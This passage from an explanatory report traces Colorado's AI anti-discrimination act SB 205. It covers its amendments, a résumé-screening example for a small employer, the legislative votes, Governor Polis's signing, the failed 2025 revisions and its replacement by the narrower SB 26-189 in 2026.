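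The relief applies only to deployers. A ten-person startup that builds a high-risk system has the same duties as Microsoft. The founders who testified about the cost of compliance therefore gained much less than the businesses that might buy their products.

### Enforcement and start dates

The introduced bill let both the attorney general and district attorneys enforce it. For the first year, a prosecutor who thought a violation could be cured had to notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. L.001 kept this arrangement, but L.003 left enforcement to the attorney general alone and removed the required notice and waiting period. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which already thought the state's prosecutors were understaffed, considered the change a step backward. No version allowed consumers to sue under the act.

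The affirmative defense, which a company can raise if the state sues it, also included a 60-day period. To use it under L.001, a company had to discover its own violation through user feedback, testing or internal review, correct it within 60 days, and show that it had mitigated any harm. It also had to follow a recognized framework for managing AI risks, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's.

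L.003 left out the requirement to cure a violation, so, read literally, it protected a company that found a violation and did nothing about it. L.006 added the words "and cures", which required the company to fix the violation as well as discover it, but did not restore the deadline or the proof of mitigation. The House floor amendments added that any framework other than the named ones must be about as strict as the act.

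The rebuttable presumption of reasonable care survived every amendment, despite objections from labor and civil liberties groups, but L.003 made it less useful to companies in two ways. To qualify for it, a company must now also follow any rules the attorney general adopts. And the presumption applies only when the attorney general sues under the act, so an employer cannot use it against a worker who brings an ordinary discrimination claim. This limit addressed the center's fear that the bill would weaken civil rights law, at least as far as the presumption was concerned.

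The introduced bill set the main duties to start on 1 July 2025. L.001 moved the date to 1 October 2025, and L.003 moved it to 1 February 2026, the date in the final bill. The governor's technology office and the founders had wanted a task force before any law, but they got a seven-month delay instead.

### A 40-employee firm that screens résumés

Suppose a Colorado firm with 40 full-time employees buys software that ranks job applicants by their résumés. The firm advertises a job, and 200 people apply. A manager reads the top 20 résumés and interviews five people. A 58-year-old applicant whom the software ranked 150th gets no reply.

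Under the introduced bill, the firm had a good argument that it owed this applicant nothing, not even a mention of the software. Ranking résumés before anyone reads them looks like a preparatory task, which the bill excluded. The manager could also say that the interviews decided the outcome, so the ranking was not a key factor.

If the firm was wrong, it had all the duties of a large employer. It had to have a risk management program, complete an impact assessment at least once a year and publish a statement about its systems. The applicant would have learned that the firm used the software, but could not have demanded reasons or appealed.

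The signed act greatly weakens the argument for exclusion because it no longer exempts preparatory tasks. The ranking is AI-generated, it assists in choosing whom to interview, and it can alter the outcome, as it did for everyone below 20th place. The firm might still call the ranking a "narrow procedural task," a phrase the act does not define, but that phrase better describes sorting files by date than ranking people by merit.

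With fewer than 50 employees, the firm can avoid the risk management program, the impact assessment, the annual review and the website statement. It must meet these conditions for as long as it uses the software:

- it does not train the software on its own data;
- it uses the software only for the intended uses the vendor disclosed;
- any further learning by the software draws on data from elsewhere;
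- it gives applicants access to any suitable impact assessment the vendor has supplied.

The firm loses the relief and has the full set of duties if it trains the software on its own past hires or grows to 50 employees.

Even with the relief, the firm must use reasonable care and tell applicants about the software before it decides. The notice must explain how to find the firm's website statement, although the firm does not have to publish one. The firm must give the 58-year-old and all other rejected applicants who live in Colorado the principal reasons for the rejection, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human if technically feasible. For a firm this size, giving those reasons and handling appeals could easily take more work than the impact assessment it no longer has to write.

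The firm must also tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovers that the software has discriminated. But it may never check for discrimination, because it does not have to carry out the annual review. The vendor has its own duty to report, and may be the only company able to notice that the software ranks older applicants low.

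## The votes, the governor's signature and the later rewrite

The firm in this example never had to do any of this. The act's main duties were due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed them to 30 June and in May 2026 replaced the act with a narrower law. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) told clients that the original act would not take effect.

SB 205 passed in 2024 mainly on Democratic votes. But after the first committee, at least one Democrat opposed the bill in every vote to advance or pass it, and some Republicans supported it in each of the three floor votes on passage.

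The Colorado General Assembly recorded eleven divided or roll-call votes, shown below. Most of the party splits come from LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) or from lists of how each member voted. The split on repassage comes from The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

| Date (2024) | Vote | Total | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Senate committee sends the bill to the floor | 3–2 | 3–0 | 0–2 |
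| 3 May | Senate adopts L.005 | 33–1 | 22–0 | 11–1 |
| 3 May | Senate passes the bill | 23–11 | 18–4 | 5–7 |
| 4 May | House committee adopts L.006 | 10–1 | 7–1 | 3–0 |
| 4 May | House committee sends the bill to the floor | 7–4 | 7–1 | 0–3 |
| 7 May | House rejects H.001 | 21–43 | At least 2 in favor | At most 19 in favor |
| 8 May | House allows an amendment on third reading | 54–9 | 44 in favor | 10 in favor |
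| 8 May | House adopts L.014 | 51–13 | 45–1 | 6–12 |
| 8 May | House passes the bill | 41–22 | 39–6 | 2–16 |
| 8 May | Senate concurs in the House's changes | 35–0 | 23–0 | 12–0 |
| 8 May | Senate repasses the bill | 28–7 | 22–1 | 6–6 |

The two committees also adopted L.001 and L.007 without objection. LegiScan's *CO SB205* (2024) lists no roll call on any amendment that either chamber adopted on second reading, including L.003, which supplied most of the act's wording.

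### The Senate

The Judiciary Committee passed Rodriguez's bill 3–2. Democrats Julie Gonzales, Dafna Michaelson Jenet and Dylan Roberts voted for it, and Republicans Bob Gardner and Kevin Van Winkle voted against it. Roberts had moved the strike-below amendment that evening, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2024), but he voted against the bill on the floor nine days later.

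The bill needed 18 votes to pass the Senate on 3 May, and 18 Democrats voted for it. Colorado Capitol Watch's *House and Senate Votes for Bill* shows that five Republicans also voted for it: Barbara Kirkmeyer, Byron Pelton, Cleave Simpson, James Smallwood and Perry Will. Besides Roberts, the Democrats who voted no were Jessie Danielson, Sonya Jaquez Lewis and Tom Sullivan. Another Democrat, Janice Marchman, had an excused absence.

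Before that vote, Rodriguez told senators that this was "scary policy because we are in scary times with technology," The Sum & Substance reported. He said the bill was not everything he had wanted, since it had originally covered a much broader range of technologies. "At the core of this bill is high-risk discrimination," he said.

When the bill came back from the House on 8 May, all 35 senators voted to accept the House's changes. Senators who opposed the bill could still vote yes if the changes improved it. Seven senators then voted against the bill itself.

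The Sum & Substance reported that one Democrat and six Republicans made up the seven. If so, at least three of the four Democrats who had voted no on 3 May changed sides, and so did at least one Republican. In the five days between the votes, the House had reduced what companies could keep secret and eased the duties of small deployers, and the AFL-CIO had stopped opposing the bill. Any of these could have changed a senator's vote, but that is a guess from the timing.

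### The House

In the House committee, Elisabeth Epps was the only Democrat to vote against the bill, joining the Republicans Scott Bottoms, Brandi Bradley and Kenneth DeGraaf. Epps also cast the only vote against L.006, the amendment that narrowed companies' grounds for withholding information. All three Republicans supported the amendment, which Bradley seconded. The Colorado General Assembly's hearing summary does not include members' comments on the bill, so it is hard to tell whether Epps thought the bill too strong or too weak.

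On the floor, the House defeated amendment H.001 by 21 votes to 43. The official vote table lists the amendment's number but not its subject. The House had only 19 Republicans, so at least two Democrats must have voted for it.

The next day the House voted 54 to 9 to allow another amendment at that late stage. It then adopted L.014 by 51 to 13 and passed the bill by 41 to 22, eight votes more than it needed. LegiScan lists only one Democrat against L.014, so at least five of the six Democrats who voted against the bill had just voted to amend it. FastDemocracy lists Epps among the yes votes on the amendment.

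Senate Republicans split evenly on the bill that day, while House Republicans opposed it 16 to 2. Both chambers voted on the same text, so the House's amendments cannot explain the difference. Rodriguez may have won some Republican votes in the Senate because he was its majority leader. Senators who had supported the bill on 3 May may also have seen no reason to change their votes on the last day of the session.

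### Polis signs "with reservations"

The Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups asked Polis to veto the bill. He signed it on 17 May and told legislators in a letter that he did so "with reservations." Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) quotes his hope that the law "furthers the conversation, especially at the national level."

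Polis, an internet entrepreneur in the late 1990s, devoted most of the letter to the law's effect on technology companies. He wrote that it created a "complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers. He also objected to regulation by individual states, because a patchwork of laws could hold back innovation and discourage competition.

Rodriguez had joined Maroney's multistate group partly to prevent a patchwork of state laws. But after Lamont threatened to veto Connecticut's bill, Rodriguez had to choose between dropping his own and making Colorado the only state with such a law. He went ahead, although the Polis administration was among those asking him to turn the bill into one creating a task force.

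Polis did welcome the 21 months before the main duties began. He asked the people affected to use that time to "fine tune the provisions" so that the law would not hamper new technologies. He preferred that Congress replace state rules with a national policy. If it did not, he wanted the legislature to amend SB 205 using evidence-based recommendations.

Ruthie Barko of TechNet, which still wanted changes, doubted that the long lead time would help if Congress did nothing, because Colorado would still be on its own.

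In the sponsors' press release of 4 June, published by Manny for Colorado, Rodriguez said Colorado was "leading the way in ensuring that AI technologies are used responsibly." But almost immediately after the signing, he, Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser signed a letter that cited the technology industry's concerns and promised to revisit the law, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

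Polis thought the law might require too much of companies, whereas Weiser's office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails, The Sum & Substance reported. Rodriguez had already given up parts of the bill that he wanted. The three men had promised to reopen the law, but their promise did not include a version that businesses and consumer advocates could both accept.

### The failed revisions of 2025

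Legislators tried twice in 2025 to revise the act. A Senate committee ended the first attempt, SB25-318, by voting 5–2 to postpone it indefinitely, which kills a bill. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* shows that Rodriguez voted to postpone it, along with three other Democrats and the Republican Larry Liston. The two no votes came from Mark Baisley and Rodney Pelton, Republicans who had opposed SB 205 on 3 May 2024.

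Polis called a special session in August, and members introduced competing AI bills. In a bipartisan 8–3 vote, the House Appropriations Committee replaced the original contents of one of them, House Bill 25B-1008, with a postponement of SB 205 from February to October 2026, Wilson reported in *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law* for Colorado Newsline.

The legislature settled on a shorter delay, to 30 June 2026. KUNC reported that businesses and consumer advocates had failed to reach a deal in either session, and that legislators moved the date to give themselves time to try again. The delay gave companies about five more months to prepare for duties that legislators openly planned to change.

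### Senate Bill 26-189

Polis then took an approach close to the one his technology office had recommended in April 2024. He formed a working group with members from technology companies, other businesses, labor and the law, and its framework led to Senate Bill 26-189. Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman sponsored the bill in the Senate, and Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon sponsored it in the House.

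The 2026 bill took eight days to pass, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. The House approved it 57–6 and the Senate 34–1. The final vote came at 1:30 a.m. on 12 May 2026, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026), and Polis signed the bill two days later.

The new law drops the term "high-risk system." It regulates automated decision-making technology that processes personal data and that a business uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). It also drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments, as IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* explains.

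The online lender that uses another company's software to score loan applicants must still tell an applicant that it uses such technology if the score materially influences the decision. After a refusal, it must explain the outcome, let the applicant correct wrong data and provide meaningful human review. It no longer has to run a program to manage the risk of discrimination, or write an assessment of that risk.

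The software company must still provide information, including the system's intended and harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, and instructions for human oversight. The company no longer has a general duty to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination.

KUNC's report described the new duties as little more than a notice and a chance to appeal. Consumer Finance Monitor lists more, including a duty to explain adverse decisions, which could matter a great deal to someone who has just been denied a loan. But a lender could accurately explain every rejection and still not notice that its software rejects one group far more often than another. The impact assessments and annual reviews in SB 205 were meant to catch that kind of pattern.

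The 40-employee firm that screens résumés would gain less from this change than a large employer, because SB 205 already offered it relief from the risk-management program and impact assessment. Its remaining duties were mostly to applicants, and the new law keeps duties of that kind. In effect, legislators gave large deployers much of the relief that the 2024 act had offered only to small ones.

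The rewrite, SB 26-189, is stricter in at least one respect. Consumer Finance Monitor found that it removes SB 205's conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies. A bank that would have qualified for one may therefore have new duties to its applicants.

The attorney general still has sole power to enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. SB 26-189 applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. When Polis signed it, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay that date.

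### How Rodriguez explained the retreat

After the vote, Rodriguez said, "Everybody lost and everybody won." He told reporters that the bill still protected consumers, but less than he would have liked. He had said something similar about SB 205 two years earlier, after giving up its rules on general-purpose models and synthetic content. This time he had given up the duty to guard against discrimination, which he had called the core of SB 205 in 2024.

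At the signing, he blamed the problem partly on timing. He said the 2024 law "was pretty aggressive" and that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He added that he had never wanted to hurt AI, which he called a great tool. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, he said the new version gave consumers real protections and ways to seek redress "without hampering innovation for developers of AI." That was close to what Polis had asked for in his 2024 letter.

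In these remarks, he explained why he had accepted less protection from systems people cannot see, but he did not withdraw his original argument that people need it. He also took some comfort in Colorado still being, in his words, the only state to have passed such legislation. ArcaMax more cautiously called Colorado one of the few states with rules on discriminatory AI in important decisions.

Coleman sponsored the rewrite because of his own experience applying for a job. He said he heard nothing when he applied as Rashad, but got the job when he applied again two weeks later as James. People had made that decision, and he did not want software to make similar ones.

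Neither Titone nor Rutinel was among the four sponsors that CBS News named. They praised SB 205 in the June 2024 press release, before any of these changes, so their praise doesn't show whether they thought the later compromise was worthwhile.

Some of the groups that had fought over SB 205 now welcomed its replacement. The Colorado Technology Association called it a more workable approach for startups and small businesses. Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO, who had opposed SB 205 in committee because it relied on companies to report themselves, called the narrower law "a good first step." Speaking for a coalition of labor and consumer groups, she said there was now a way to hold developers accountable when their technology led to discrimination.

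Republicans had their own reason to support the rewrite. CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* reports that Senator Lisa Frizell said SB 205 had already driven some technology businesses out of Colorado. She gave no figures in that statement, and any companies that left because of the law would have done so before its duties took effect.

Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for SB 26-189, saying some regulation was better than none. But he said it did "nowhere near enough" to protect people from systems that even their developers and deployers sometimes do not understand. He wants consumers to be able to sue, which no version of SB 205 allowed, and promised to make the legislature debate the law again.
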